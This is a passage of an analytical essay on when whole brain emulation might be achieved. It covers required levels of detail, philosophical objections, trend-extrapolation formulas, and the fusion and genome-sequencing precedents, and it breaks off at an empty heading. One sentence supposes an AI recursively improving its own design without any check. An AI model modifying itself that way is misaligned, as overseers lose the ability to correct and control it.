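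Even at a single level, the requirement depends on how coarse a model one accepts. The electrophysiology figure is equivalent to 10^11 FLOP/s per human neuron, with each neuron divided into 10,000 compartments. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate 0.3 to 4 million FLOP/s for a mouse neuron modeled as a single point or as five compartments. Mouse neurons are simpler than human ones, but most of the difference comes from the choice of model.

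Computing speed is only one requirement for emulation. Between levels 4 and 6, the required speed grows ten-million-fold, but the required memory grows only from 8,000 to a million terabytes. Modellers who choose a less detailed level save computing power but need more theory, because physicists understand the basic mechanics of molecules well, whereas what a whole brain region computes is probably very complicated. No single quantity therefore measures the distance to emulation at every level.

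### What neuroscientists think a copy needs

Participants in an informal poll at the 2007 workshop generally favoured levels 4 to 6. Two were more optimistic about higher-level models, and two thought that elements of levels 8 and 9 might be necessary, at least at first. Fiala expected that capturing what is specific to an individual brain would require at least level 4, and that capturing everything ion channels and proteins contribute would probably require level 6 or deeper.

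Sandberg and Bostrom focused their roadmap on the range the poll favoured. They accepted its width because, if computing power keeps growing exponentially, a tenfold increase in the requirement delays emulation by only about five years. But going from level 4 to level 6 takes seven such increases, so the choice between them moves the date by decades. The first emulation may also need a deeper level than later ones, because its makers will not yet know which details they can safely omit.

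A larger survey found no more agreement. For *What are memories made of?*, Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie (2025) asked 312 neuroscientists how brains store long-term memories, which an emulation of an individual would have to preserve. About 70% agreed that lasting changes in connections and synaptic strengths matter more than molecular or subcellular details. But when given a list of features, from quantum states up to structures about 500 nanometres across, most thought that reading out a memory would require measuring the types and locations of at least some individual biomolecules. These answers are compatible, since the strength of a synapse may depend on its molecules. Still, there is a wide gap between the atomic-level details that most respondents would ignore and the details they were sure a scan must capture.

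The respondents also estimated the probability that someone could in theory emulate an animal, including its long-term memories, from a well-preserved brain and general knowledge of its species. The median estimate was 40%, and it rose to 62% if researchers had also recorded from that animal's brain cells. Only 7% to 12% of the scientists who received the survey responded, so the exact percentages may not represent the field. Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues compared memory research with genetics, where the known unit of the code for proteins is the codon, a triplet of DNA letters. Memory researchers agree that synapses are crucial but have not agreed on an equivalent unit for memory.

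### Mandelbaum's objection

Sandberg and Bostrom defined an emulation as a model that has "all relevant properties" of the original. Mandelbaum replied in *Everything and More* that which properties are relevant depends on what a mind is, and that theories of the mind differ on this. He concluded that the uncertainty would remain even if no data were missing.

In the higher-order thought theory of consciousness, a mental state is conscious when another mental state is about it. In the global workspace theory, a state is conscious when it is available to many other processes, such as reasoning and speech. Both theories define consciousness by the role a state plays, and a computer could in principle fill the same role. In the biological theory, which the philosopher Ned Block has defended, consciousness depends on the brain's particular machinery, including its conversion of information between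 electrical and chemical form.

Block's case rests partly on an experiment in which people glimpse twelve letters in three rows. They can report three or four letters from whichever row the experimenter then points out, but without a cue they can report only three or four letters in total. Block infers that people consciously see all twelve letters, so experience must be richer than what the mind makes available for report. Mandelbaum claimed only that the biological theory is one of the few live options. If it is true, a perfect wiring diagram running on a computer would not be conscious.

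Mandelbaum also had an argument from chemistry that does not depend on any theory of consciousness. A connectome leaves out neuromodulators, chemicals such as serotonin and dopamine that change how neurons respond. In the worm *C. elegans*, they act on every neuron and synapse and can activate or silence an entire circuit. Drugs can make a person calm or excited, probably without altering the connectome. Mandelbaum concluded that defenders of emulation must either accept the biological theory or look for the mind's workings below the level of the neuron. If they do the latter, a copy needs far more data than a wiring diagram contains, possibly down to individual molecules.

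Mineault (2026) also noted in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* that a connectome gives the number of synapses between two neurons, but not their strength, the time a signal takes to cross them, or each neuron's electrical properties.

The argument from chemistry refutes the view that a wiring diagram is enough, but Sandberg and Bostrom did not hold that view. In 2008 scientists knew of about ten major neurotransmitters and more than 200 neuromodulators. The roadmap rates those still undiscovered as "very likely" to be necessary for emulation, and its levels 5 and 6 already include the effects of modulation. Sandberg and Bostrom expected the extra chemistry to be only a minor implementation problem. Mandelbaum's second option is therefore close to what most of the workshop already assumed. His objection still weakens the case for a clear metric, because a laboratory that has mapped half of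 a connectome is not halfway to an emulation, and nobody has a complete list of what else to map.

The argument from consciousness applies most directly to criteria 6b and 6c, which Sandberg and Bostrom had set aside. They wrote that emulation up through criterion 6a does not appear to depend on any strong metaphysical assumptions. Mandelbaum anticipated this kind of reply. He argued that uploads are useful only if they want to do something, and that wanting seems to involve feeling. Without feelings, uploads might have no desires, and on many theories a creature without desires has no beliefs either. They would then be "giant calculators" that nobody knew how to motivate.

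But a lack of motivation would show up in behaviour. An emulated mouse with no motivation to eat would fail criterion 4, and its makers would know that something was missing. If an emulated accountant worked as diligently as the original, it would meet criterion 6a whether or not it felt anything. Mandelbaum's argument is a reason to expect some emulations to fail, but it doesn't show that the failures would be undetectable.

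### Finding the level by experiment

Sandberg and Bostrom proposed finding the right level of detail by trial and error on small systems. Researchers would model a piece of nervous tissue at several resolutions and compare each model with the original. If a coarse model reproduces the functions that matter, the finer details are unnecessary for that tissue. Alternatively, they could start with the most detailed model possible and simplify it until its behaviour noticeably changed. The retina is a promising candidate because it is accessible and fairly well understood.

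They also suggested a test with a whole animal, in which an experimenter trains a snail or an insect, scans its brain, and checks whether the emulation still shows the trained response. This is a small version of criterion 5, and it doesn't require a settled theory of consciousness.

This is the best reply to Mandelbaum, but the experiments would reveal the target only after someone had built good emulations of small brains. Until then, forecasters can't know how much work remains. The answer also might not apply to humans. Mandelbaum thought it reasonable to suppose that neuromodulators play an even greater role in human brains than in worms.

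The results can also be hard to judge. In March 2026 Eon Systems, a start-up, released a video of a virtual fruit fly that walked, groomed itself and looked for food. In the announcement, *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly*, the company's chief executive claimed "91% behavior accuracy" from four ingredients: a map of which neurons connect, the number of synapses between them, a list of which neurons excite and which inhibit, and a simple rule for when a neuron fires (Andregg, 2026).

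According to *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet*, a critique of the announcement, the brain model did far less than the video suggested. Every 15 milliseconds, the software simulated activity in about 140,000 simplified neurons, read the output of a few hand-picked ones, and turned it into a command such as "walk forward" or "groom". Controllers built into the virtual body then moved the legs. In a living fly, about 15,000 neurons in the ventral nerve cord, the counterpart of a spinal cord, control the legs, and the model included none of them. A script with three rules (groom if dusty, feed if there is sugar, otherwise walk) would have produced much the same video. Eon had acknowledged in a technical post that it chose some of the links between brain and body by hand, and that the work did not prove that structure alone is sufficient.

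Behaviour is evidence about a brain model only when nothing else in the system could have produced it. The Carboncopies Foundation, which promotes emulation research, argued in *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* that even random signals could look like fly behaviour if they passed through a fly-like body. It wanted researchers to compare internal activity instead. For example, a fly has a ring of neurons that works as a compass. Activity moves around the ring as the fly turns, and an emulation should show the same movement. The foundation added that the field had not yet agreed on a full list of success criteria.

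A newer connectome, of a male fly, removed one obstacle by including the ventral nerve cord, so a simulated brain could in principle control a body directly. Its release prompted many online demos, including one of a fly playing the video game Beat Saber. But in September 2026 Mineault found that most of the demos whose code he could find did not run the full loop from sensation to movement.

### The "minimal brain emulation" standard

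Seventeen years after the roadmap, Zanichelli and colleagues still described what biological detail a faithful emulation needs as "a central, unresolved question". They wrote that scientists poorly understand the importance of features including neuromodulators, particular proteins, direct electrical junctions between neurons, and the glial cells that surround and support neurons.

Zanichelli and colleagues' standard for a "minimal brain emulation" sets a threshold while that question remains open. They grade a model's construction by seven features: the accuracy of its wiring, the share of neurons it includes, its variety of cell types, its plasticity, the detail of each neuron, its neuromodulation and its time resolution. A pure simulation might have random connections, one type of neuron, a fixed network and no neuromodulation. At the emulation end of the scale, a model has a complete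 connectome with verified synapses, diverse cell types, connections that grow and disappear, neurons divided into compartments, several interacting neuromodulatory systems, and time steps of microseconds or less. A separate scale for what the model does covers the complexity of its behaviour, its personality traits, how it handles unfamiliar situations, and whether it can learn over seconds, days or years.

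The standard would have helped in the dispute over the fly. The four ingredients of Eon's model distinguish neurons only as excitatory or inhibitory and include no neuromodulation, so on both features the model is much closer to a simulation than to an emulation, however lifelike the video looks.

The standard is a more complete measure of distance than a connectome because it also shows which other features a model lacks. But the threshold reflects what Zanichelli and colleagues consider necessary, and they had no successful emulation to derive it from. They recommended collecting structural, functional and molecular data from the same individual worms, fruit flies and young zebrafish to find out which details matter. The standard is too strict if an emulated worm behaves correctly with much simpler neurons, and not strict enough if a model meets every requirement but still doesn't behave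 like the original.

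## How a trend is turned into a date

Suppose neuroscientists agreed on a level of detail for the emulation and accepted the roadmap's estimate of the computing speed it needs. A forecaster could then work out when a fast enough computer will be affordable, if the price of computing keeps falling at a known rate. Premise 3 is that such trends exist and will last long enough.

### The formula

One line of arithmetic turns a requirement into a year:

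year = base year + D × log10(R ÷ C)

R is the requirement, C is the capacity that a fixed budget buys in the base year, and D is the decade time, the number of years it takes for that capacity to grow tenfold. The logarithm is the number of tenfold increases from C to R.

Sandberg and Bostrom did this calculation twice for a budget of $1 million, measuring speed in FLOP/s, or arithmetic operations per second. The optimistic version assumes that the budget buys 10^15 FLOP/s in 2008 and that the decade time is 3.7 years, the rate at which the world's 500 fastest supercomputers had improved since 1993. The cautious version follows ordinary computers, which reach 10^15 FLOP/s for $1 million only in 2023 and have a decade time of 6.4 years. An electrophysiological model needs 10^22 FLOP/s, which is seven tenfold increases away:

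2008 + 3.7 × 7 = 2033.9

2023 + 6.4 × 7 = 2067.8

The table gives the years the roadmap published, which differ from the formula by a year in places because of rounding.

| Level of emulation | Speed needed (FLOP/s) | Fast enough, supercomputer trend | Fast enough, ordinary computers | Enough memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spiking neurons | 10^18 | 2019 | 2042 | 2019 |
| Electrophysiology | 10^22 | 2033 | 2068 | 2019 |
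| Metabolome | 10^25 | 2044 | 2087 | 2029 |
| Single molecules | 10^43 | 2111 | 2201 | 2069 |

If the true requirement is ten times larger than the estimate, the logarithm goes up by one and the date moves back by one decade time, which is 3.7 years on one trend and 6.4 on the other. Errors in the decade time can shift the date more, because the formula multiplies them by the number of tenfold increases still to come. When Sandberg and Bostrom fitted the trend for ordinary computers to different twenty-year periods, they got decade times from about 3.5 to 8.7 years, with 5.6 as a middle estimate. (These are for instructions per second. Arithmetic speed grows a little more slowly, so the corresponding middle estimate is 6.4.) Over that range, the date for electrophysiology runs from 2045 to 2102. Sandberg's 2014 model carried uncertainties like this through to the final date.

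Each year in the table is the earliest in which one resource is sufficient. For electrophysiology, $1 million buys enough memory in 2019 but not enough speed until 2033 or 2068, so speed determines the date. The roadmap's tables give no date for how fast processors can access memory. The amount of memory a dollar buys had been growing tenfold every 4.8 years, but access time took 18.9 years to fall tenfold. An emulation probably has to update most of its contents at every time step, so slow access could limit it even with fast processors and plenty of memory. Sandberg and Bostrom suggested that designers might have to use many more processors, each with its own small memory. Even a computer that meets all these requirements could not run an emulation without a scanned brain and a working model of it.

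### What $1 million buys in 2026

The optimistic dates assume that $1 million bought 10^15 FLOP/s in 2008, which is about a hundred times too much. That is roughly the speed of Roadrunner, a supercomputer at Los Alamos that cost about $100 million. An appendix to the roadmap puts the performance of such machines at about 10 million FLOP/s per dollar, so $1 million bought about 10^13 FLOP/s. The projection has performance per dollar growing tenfold every 3.7 years, so correcting the error adds 7.4 years to every date in the supercomputer column. Spiking neurons move from 2019 to 2026, and electrophysiology from 2033 to 2041.

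The growth rate was also too high. El Capitan, an American machine that took first place in the supercomputer ranking in November 2024, ran at about 1.7 × 10^18 FLOP/s and reportedly cost about $600 million, or about 3 × 10^15 FLOP/s for each $1 million. That is nearly 300 times what Roadrunner offered, and it implies a decade time of six to seven years. The ranking records speed but not price, and its machines had become tenfold faster every 3.7 years partly because their owners kept buying bigger ones, which doesn't help a project with a fixed budget.

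The cautious trend was much more accurate. It implies that $1 million should buy a little under 3 × 10^15 FLOP/s in 2026, which is about what El Capitan delivers per $1 million. Both machines' speeds are for 64-bit arithmetic, which keeps about 16 significant digits.

Less precise arithmetic is cheaper. Nvidia's H100, an AI chip released in 2022, can do about 10^15 operations per second on 16-bit numbers, which keep about three digits. At roughly $30,000 a chip, $1 million buys about 3 × 10^16 FLOP/s at this precision, counting only the chips. It is unclear whether an emulation could work at this precision. Sandberg and Bostrom allowed only 8 bits of memory for each variable in an electrophysiological model, which suggests that it might, but they took their supercomputer speeds from the 64-bit ranking. Their optimistic date for the spiking neuron level, which needs 10^18 FLOP/s, was 2019,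 but in 2026 $1 million buys only about 1/30 of that at 16 bits and about 1/300 at 64 bits.

### How well trends predict

Two forecasts for one technology are a weak test. In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (2013), Nagy, Farmer and colleagues collected the unit costs of 62 technologies, from transistors to beer, over periods of 10 to 39 years. They used hindcasting, in which a researcher pretends to be at some past date, fits a rule to the data available by then, and checks its forecasts against what happened next.

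Moore's law and Wright's law are the best known of the six rules tested. Wright's law gave the best forecasts, and Moore's law was close behind. Under Moore's law, in its general form, cost falls by a constant percentage each year. Under Wright's law, which the engineer Theodore Wright proposed for aeroplanes in 1936, cost falls by a constant percentage each time the total number of units produced doubles. The results were close because total production had grown roughly exponentially in almost every case, which makes the two rules predict almost the same costs.

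Nagy and colleagues tested a rule that combined the two. It fitted past data well but forecast so badly that they dropped it from the comparison. A good fit to the past is therefore weak evidence that a rule can forecast. *From Sputnik to Starship*, for example, reports that the cost of launching a kilogram into space has followed Wright's law very closely since the turn of the century, but this is a fit to past launches.

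Errors grow with the length of the forecast. Nagy and colleagues used data up to 2009 to project that electricity from home solar panels would cost 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, with an expected error range of 3 to 12 cents. For 2030, they projected 2 cents, with a range of 0.4 to 11 cents.

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, worked out how quickly the errors should grow. They treated the logarithm of a technology's cost, y, as a random walk with drift:

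y(t) = y(t−1) + μ + n(t)

Each year the cost changes by an average amount μ, which is negative if the technology is improving, plus a random shock n. The shocks accumulate. A bad year raises the starting point for every year after it, and nothing pulls the cost back to the old trend line. A forecaster who estimates μ from the last m yearly changes and looks τ years ahead should expect a squared error of about

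K² × (τ + τ²/m)

where K is the typical size of a shock. The first term comes from shocks that have yet to happen. The second comes from having estimated μ from a short record, and for long forecasts it dominates. With five past changes to work from, the typical error is about 1.1K one year ahead and 10K twenty years ahead.

Farmer and Lafond tested the formula on 6,391 hindcasts for 53 technologies, up to twenty years ahead. The errors grew with the forecast horizon much as predicted, but the squared errors were about twice as large as they should have been. This is probably because shocks tend to come in runs, with one unusually good year often following another. When Farmer and Lafond added this effect to the model and chose its strength to match the errors, the model fitted well at nearly every horizon. Progress tended to be a little slower than forecast over the longest horizons, but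 few technologies had records long enough to test that.

The same model gives a rough idea of how far off a forecast date might be, because dividing the error in y by the yearly rate of improvement converts it into years. For a target 25 years away, using all the past data and Farmer and Lafond's allowance for runs of shocks, the typical error is about four years if the technology behaves like transistors, which improved quickly and fairly steadily. It is more than thirteen years for a technology like solar modules, whose progress was much less steady.

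Both errors are small compared with the uncertainty about what an emulation needs. Having to simulate the metabolome rather than just spiking neurons would delay the forecast date by 26 years on the supercomputer trend and 45 years on the trend for ordinary computers. If computing does behave like transistors, the trend is more reliable than the estimate of what an emulation requires.

But Farmer and Lafond tested trends under easier conditions than real forecasters face. They started with 66 technologies and removed 13 whose costs had shown no statistically significant fall, including nuclear electricity, which became more expensive. They could do this because they had the whole record, but a forecaster in the 1960s did not yet know that the cost of nuclear power would not fall.

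### Time or production

The difference between the two laws matters when a technology has no mass market. Scanning brain tissue will get cheaper as the years pass if Moore's law is right, but if Wright's law is right, it will get cheaper as laboratories do more of it, and a field with few laboratories could wait a long time for costs to fall.

The historical data do little to settle the question. Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, compared the two laws on 51 technologies. Wright's law did only slightly better, even though they gave it an advantage by assuming that forecasters knew future production in advance. They showed mathematically that Wright's law can outperform Moore's law only if total production grows unevenly, and a running total smooths out most of the ups and downs in yearly output. They concluded that Moore's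 law is more convenient when business continues as usual, but that Wright's law can also predict the effect of a government paying for more production, if production does cause costs to fall.

Even forecasters who agree on Wright's law and on the rate of learning can reach different forecasts. *The structure of technological learning*, a study of machines that split water to make hydrogen, found that projections also differ materially depending on whether experience with one design, or in one region, is assumed to lower costs for the others. Brain scanning has a similar problem because there are several competing kinds of microscope, and progress on one may not help the rest.

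### Trends and expert judgement

The main alternative to extending a trend is to ask experts. Meng, Way and colleagues (2021) compared the two methods on six energy technologies in *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*. They took experts' past forecasts, used Moore's and Wright's laws to produce forecasts from the data available at the time, and checked both against costs in 2019.

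According to *How reliable are forecasts of future energy technology costs*, a summary of the study by CORDIS, the European Commission's research news service, the trend forecasts had a closer central estimate than the experts' forecasts did for five of the six technologies. The actual cost was also much more likely to fall within the trend forecasts' stated range. For 2030, the experts generally gave narrower ranges than the models did, although their record gave little reason for the extra confidence.

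Both methods underestimated progress in almost every case. Meng and colleagues thought the likely cause was a change across the whole energy sector, as policies and market forces pushed several technologies forward together. If so, the six technologies provide less evidence than six independent tests would. None of the forecasts reached more than ten years ahead, and most dates for emulation are much further off.

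Experts may be more useful if forecasters instead ask them to rate how complex a design is and how much each installation needs customising, which they can judge reliably. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* describes a method that Sievert and colleagues published in 2024, which uses these ratings to project costs for technologies too new to have a trend. The forecaster looks up how quickly costs fell for older technologies with similar ratings. For solar panels, onshore wind and concentrated solar power, 83% to 100% of the projected cost ranges overlapped with actual costs. Nobody seems to have tried this method on brain scanning, but it suits a field with few machines and little cost history.

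### Genome sequencing

Genome sequencing, which reads the order of the chemical letters in an organism's DNA, had both a natural precedent and a clear measure of progress. Cells copy their DNA letter by letter before they divide, and most sequencing machines use a version of the enzyme that does the copying. Laboratories could track progress by the cost of sequencing one human genome.

The National Human Genome Research Institute, a US government agency, put that cost at about $95 million in September 2001 and about $7 million in October 2007. These figures imply a decade time of about 5.4 years, close to the trend in computing. Anyone who put them into the date formula in 2007 would have expected a genome to cost $1,250 in about 2028, but the cost fell to that level by October 2015.

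Costs fell so fast because new machines could read millions of short DNA fragments at once. They replaced a method from the 1970s, and in 2008 alone the cost of a genome fell by about 90%. The trend up to 2007 mostly reflected improvements to the old method, so it revealed little about the new one. In Farmer and Lafond's data, DNA sequencing has both the fastest average improvement of any technology, about 57% a year, and the largest shocks. In a typical year, the cost could differ from the trend by a factor of more than two.

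Sequencing turned out better than forecast, and something similar could happen to the cost of scanning brains. But sequencing is an unusually favourable case, because people tracked the cost of reading the letters, and reading them all cheaply was the goal. An emulation project with cheap computing would still have to make the scan and the model.

### Fusion

The Sun runs on nuclear fusion, in which light atomic nuclei join and release energy, so nobody doubts that it is physically possible. Engineers have also had a good measure of progress since 1955, when the British engineer John Lawson worked out what a useful fusion reactor would need. The fuel has to be hot enough and dense enough, and it has to hold its heat for long enough. Multiplying the three quantities gives the triple product:

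n × T × τ

where n is the density, T is the temperature and τ is the time for which the fuel keeps its energy. Physicists can calculate roughly how large this must be for a reactor to produce more energy than its operators put in to heat the fuel. The threshold follows from known physics, so fusion has a much better-defined requirement than brain emulation does.

*Progress toward fusion energy breakeven and gain* (Wurzel and Hsu, 2021) compiles the results of experiments since the 1950s, and their 2025 paper, *Continuing progress toward fusion energy breakeven and gain*, updates them. The table tracks the record for tokamaks, which hold hot fuel in a doughnut-shaped magnetic field. The units are thousands of electronvolts (for temperature) times seconds per cubic metre.

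| Year | Tokamak | Triple product |
|---|---|---|
| 1969 | T-3 | 2.0 × 10^16 |
| 1978 | Alcator A | 2.4 × 10^19 |
| 1984 | Alcator C | 1.2 × 10^20 |
| 1991 | JET | 6.1 × 10^20 |
| 1995 | TFTR | 7.9 × 10^20 |
| 2027 (planned) | SPARC | 6.2 × 10^21 |
| 2039 (planned) | ITER | 7.4 × 10^21 |

Between 1969 and 1984 the record rose 6,000-fold, or tenfold about every four years, which is as fast as anything in computing. ITER, the international reactor under construction in France, should reach about 60 times the 1984 record. Extending the trend from 1984 puts that level in 1991, but the actual record that year was about a twelfth of ITER's figure. By 2025 no tokamak had beaten the record that TFTR, at Princeton, set thirty years earlier. Planned dates were also slipping. Between their two papers, Wurzel and Hsu changed the date for SPARC from 2025 to 2027 and the date for ITER from 2035 to 2039.

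Other kinds of fusion experiment also made fast early gains that slowed near breakeven. Wurzel and Hsu reported that people commonly blame the slowdown on the cost of the machines. Early tokamaks were cheap enough for many laboratories to build, but ITER's cost has passed $25 billion. Priorities also changed. JET ran two more campaigns with reactor fuel in 2021 and 2023, mainly to practise long pulses and prepare for ITER rather than to set a record for the triple product.

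The first fusion experiment to break even was at the National Ignition Facility in California, which isn't a tokamak but compresses a pellet of fuel with lasers. In December 2022 it got 1.5 times as much energy out of a pellet as the lasers had delivered to it, and by April 2025 it had reached 4.13 times. A forecaster who followed only the leading tokamaks would have missed this result.

The triple product had also become a poor guide by then. It falls in the laser facility's best shots, because the burning fuel blows itself apart sooner. Even for tokamaks, the same triple product can correspond to different energy gains, because a very high temperature can inflate it. TFTR holds the record because its fuel was exceptionally hot, but JET produced more fusion energy per unit of heating in 1997 with a lower triple product. Wurzel and Hsu warn readers to check the temperature behind any claimed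 figure. FLOP/s has a similar weakness, because it doesn't reflect differences in precision or in how quickly a processor can access its memory.

A fusion power station needs a high triple product, but it also needs materials that survive the radiation, a supply of tritium fuel, permission to operate and a price that customers will pay. The trend in the triple product, which is what everybody plotted, doesn't show when these other requirements will be met, just as the trend in the price of computing doesn't show when a brain model will be ready.

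### Would the trend survive a different history?

Sequencing beat its trend and fusion fell behind. Past data alone may not show in advance which trends are fragile, since fusion's record looked excellent until the early 1980s.

*The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) proposes a check called counterfactual resiliency for models that extend a pattern without explaining its cause. The forecaster imagines that history had gone slightly differently and asks whether the pattern would still have appeared. If small, plausible changes would have broken it, then the model is wrong, the usual view of history is wrong, or the model has a hidden assumption that needs to be stated.

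Robin Hanson treated the growth of the human brain, hunting, farming and industry as a series of revolutions, and used their timing to predict when the next one would come and how fast it would be. The pattern looks fragile. A different climate could have confined early humans to a few regions and changed the dates of hunting and farming. The ancient Greeks might have started a slower industrial revolution, or Europe might have had little coal and industrialized later. His prediction works only if the timing follows a rule, but in standard accounts of history the timing depends a great deal on luck.

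Moore's law did much better. Armstrong and colleagues found it hard to think of a reliable way to break it, as long as technological civilisation survived. One could argue that it depends on a free market, which would be a hidden assumption revealed by the check. They described the method as new and in need of refinement, and meant it to show where people disagree rather than to rule models out.

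The check would have been useful for fusion in 1984. New records mostly came from new machines, and a handful of governments decided which ones to build. If two or three of those decisions had gone the other way, the curve would have looked different. The trend for the fastest supercomputers shares some of this weakness, because it depends on a few buyers being willing to spend more each time. The price of ordinary computing depends on a mass market, and it is hard to imagine a small change that would have stopped millions of customers from buying. Brain scanning is more like fusion, because the field is so small that gaining or losing one large grant could change the trend.

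Sorting trends this way relies on judgement about histories that never happened, and a forecaster who likes a trend may find it easy to imagine that it would have survived. It also can't detect a physical limit, because a limit would stop the trend in every version of history.

Sandberg and Bostrom expected the exponential trends in computing to break at some point, and cited a 2004 study that identified heat as the next obstacle for massively parallel machines. The study estimated that the last generation of conventional supercomputers would reach between 10^18 and 10^21 FLOP/s. Machines in that range could run an emulation based on spiking neurons, but one based on electrophysiology needs 10^22 FLOP/s, and the roadmap's dates for it assume that the trend continues beyond that range. The semiconductor industry was fairly confident in its own plan only as far as 2016. Sandberg and Bostrom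 listed several technologies that might replace the silicon chip, including superconducting circuits and optical computers, and described the choice between them as conjectural.

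## Hard work and new ideas

A correct forecast of computing prices gives a date for emulation only if premise 4 holds and no new idea is needed. If the premise is true of emulation and false of AGI, that would explain why emulation is easier to forecast.

### Grind and insight

Armstrong and colleagues distinguish achievements that take grind from those that take insight. Grind means applying hard work and resources with confidence that they will be enough. Insight means a new and unexpected idea, which no amount of work is certain to produce. They treat the difference as a matter of degree.

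People can often predict grind quite well. Managers tend to be good at estimating how long a project will take if they aren't directly involved. Armstrong and colleagues suggested Moore's law as the ultimate example, because the work of many engineers in many fields averages out to a fairly predictable exponential. Their example of insight was the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the zeros of a function that mathematicians use to estimate how often prime numbers occur. Bernhard Riemann posed it in 1859, and it was still unsolved in 2014 despite extensive research. If building AGI is as hard as solving the Riemann hypothesis, they wrote, forecasts of its date are much less reliable and need much larger error bars.

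A forecast that assumes hard work will be enough can still be wrong. Most forecasts that use Moore's law to date AGI assume that people will be able to build it once computers are fast enough, and the forecaster has to argue for that assumption. Armstrong and colleagues thought the emulation roadmap was one of the few predictions with a convincing argument for such an assumption. They also noted that the roadmap contains testable predictions about the near and medium term, which are rare in AI forecasts.

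But a careful plan by capable people can still be wrong about how much insight it needs. In 1955 John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky, Nathaniel Rochester and Claude Shannon proposed that ten people spend two months at Dartmouth College studying how to make machines use language, form abstractions and improve themselves. They expected a significant advance on at least one such problem in that time. Armstrong and colleagues found that the four organisers broke the problem down well, anticipated several real difficulties and knew as much about computers as anyone. Their prediction would have seemed the most reliable available at the time, but it was badly wrong, probably because they had a record of solving problems that looked similar. Nobody had yet realised that parsing an English sentence is much harder for a computer than advanced calculation. The emulation roadmap is also a careful plan by capable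 people, so it could have a similar hidden difficulty.

### Ninety-five dates for human-level AI

Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, collected 257 predictions about AI from 1950 to 2012, 95 of which gave a timeline for human-level AI. Armstrong and colleagues left out dates beyond 2100 and found that the rest had a standard deviation of 26 years, with no sign of convergence. The standard deviation was 26 years for experts and 27 for everyone else. In more than a third of the predictions, AI was between 15 and 25 years away, and the predictions that had already failed followed the same pattern.

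The figure of 26 years overstates how much forecasters disagreed at any one time, because it pools predictions made over 62 years. If one person in each of those years had predicted AI in exactly twenty years, the predicted dates would have a standard deviation of about 18 years, even though everyone used the same rule. The popularity of "about twenty years" is stronger evidence against the forecasts. If people had been measuring how far away AI was, their estimates should have shrunk as the decades passed.

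Armstrong and colleagues explain the poor record using the work of the psychologist James Shanteau, which suggests that the quality of expert judgement depends mainly on the task. Experts tend to do well on repetitive, fairly predictable tasks that they can break into parts and analyse objectively, with tools to help them decide. They also do better when they judge things rather than behaviour, when those things stay the same, when experts agree about what they are looking at, and when people expect some errors. Above all, experts need feedback, preferably immediately. A weather forecaster finds out the next day whether it rained, but someone who predicted in 1970 that AI would arrive by 2000 had to wait thirty years to find out they were wrong. Predicting AI timelines clearly meets only one of Shanteau's conditions, which is that people expect some errors.

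Forecasting the date of the first brain emulation has most of the same disadvantages, since it will happen at most once. But parts of the problem, such as computing prices, provide new data every year, and everyone can agree on what a chip costs. Armstrong and colleagues recommended breaking a problem into parts like this and asking experts to design a simple model instead of guessing a date. This improves the forecast only for parts that someone can measure.

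Newer evidence also shows little difference between experts and other good forecasters. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together specialists and "superforecasters" (people with a record of accurate predictions) to forecast risks from AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that the two groups did about equally well overall on 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025.

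Forecasters remain uncertain about when very capable AI will arrive. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) reports forecasts of when AI will outperform strong professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming this happens by 2100, experts gave a median date of 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The superforecasters' median was 2047.

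### Bostrom's argument from precursors

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom made a more limited claim about timing. Emulation depends on several difficult technologies, and as long as people can see that these are missing, they can be confident that emulation is not imminent. They can't be as confident about AI, because someone might unexpectedly have the right idea and need only an ordinary computer to carry it out. *Superintelligence Reading Group 3*, an online discussion of the chapter, summarises one way this could lead to a sudden change: a modest AI improves its own design, and the improved version does the same.

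This argument doesn't depend on premise 4, because a missing idea would only delay emulation further. But a forecaster can't use the argument to determine whether emulation will take forty years or four hundred.

Bostrom also pointed out that the amount of warning depends on which technology arrives last. If it is computing power, laboratories will probably emulate a worm, then a mouse, and only much later a person, as computers become powerful enough for each larger brain. But if laboratories already have detailed human scans and plenty of computers, and lack only a good model of how neurons work, they might go from a small animal to a human quickly once someone finds that model.

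One participant in the reading group gave another reason for thinking that emulation was unusually likely to cause an abrupt jump. Most technologies improve gradually because people design them step by step, but emulation would copy a finished design. The participant compared this to picking the lock on a nearby store of an advanced civilisation's nanotechnology. Better lock-picking tools would yield no nanotechnology until the lock opened. Someone could therefore be sure that emulation won't happen this year and still get little warning when it does.

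The AI half of Bostrom's argument looks weaker in 2026 than it did in 2014. Companies have built the most capable AI systems with enormous numbers of specialised chips, and outsiders can count the chips and see the data centres. If AGI comes from the same approach, it has visible precursors too. But a new method could still make AGI possible on much smaller computers, and companies don't always reveal what their unreleased models can do.

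### The idea that emulation may lack

Premise 4 is most doubtful at the step from scan to running model. A scan shows a neuron's structure but not its activity, so researchers have to find the rules that connect the two, and they have only partly done so even for small animals.

Finding the rules that relate a neuron's structure to its activity might take only hard work. Laboratories could record from thousands of living neurons of one type, scan the same cells, work out the rules for that type, and then move on to the next. A forecaster could count how many types remained. But it will take new ideas if the rules within a type depend on something nobody has thought to measure.

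*Superintelligence Reading Group 3* suggested that someone measure progress in neuroscience and extrapolate it to forecast this stage, but added that good metrics seemed hard to find. Microscopes, for example, can already see finer detail than an emulation needs, so resolution is a poor measure of progress. The constraint is how much tissue they can scan in a given time. Armstrong and colleagues' favourable judgement therefore fits scanning and computing better than it fits modelling.

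Experts also disagree about how much emulation will contribute to AI. The reading group cited a survey by Vincent Müller and Bostrom that asked which research approaches might contribute most to human-level machine intelligence. Emulation was among the choices of 46% of respondents at AGI conferences, but no respondent from a list of the hundred most-cited authors in AI chose it.

### Whether ideas arrive at a steady rate

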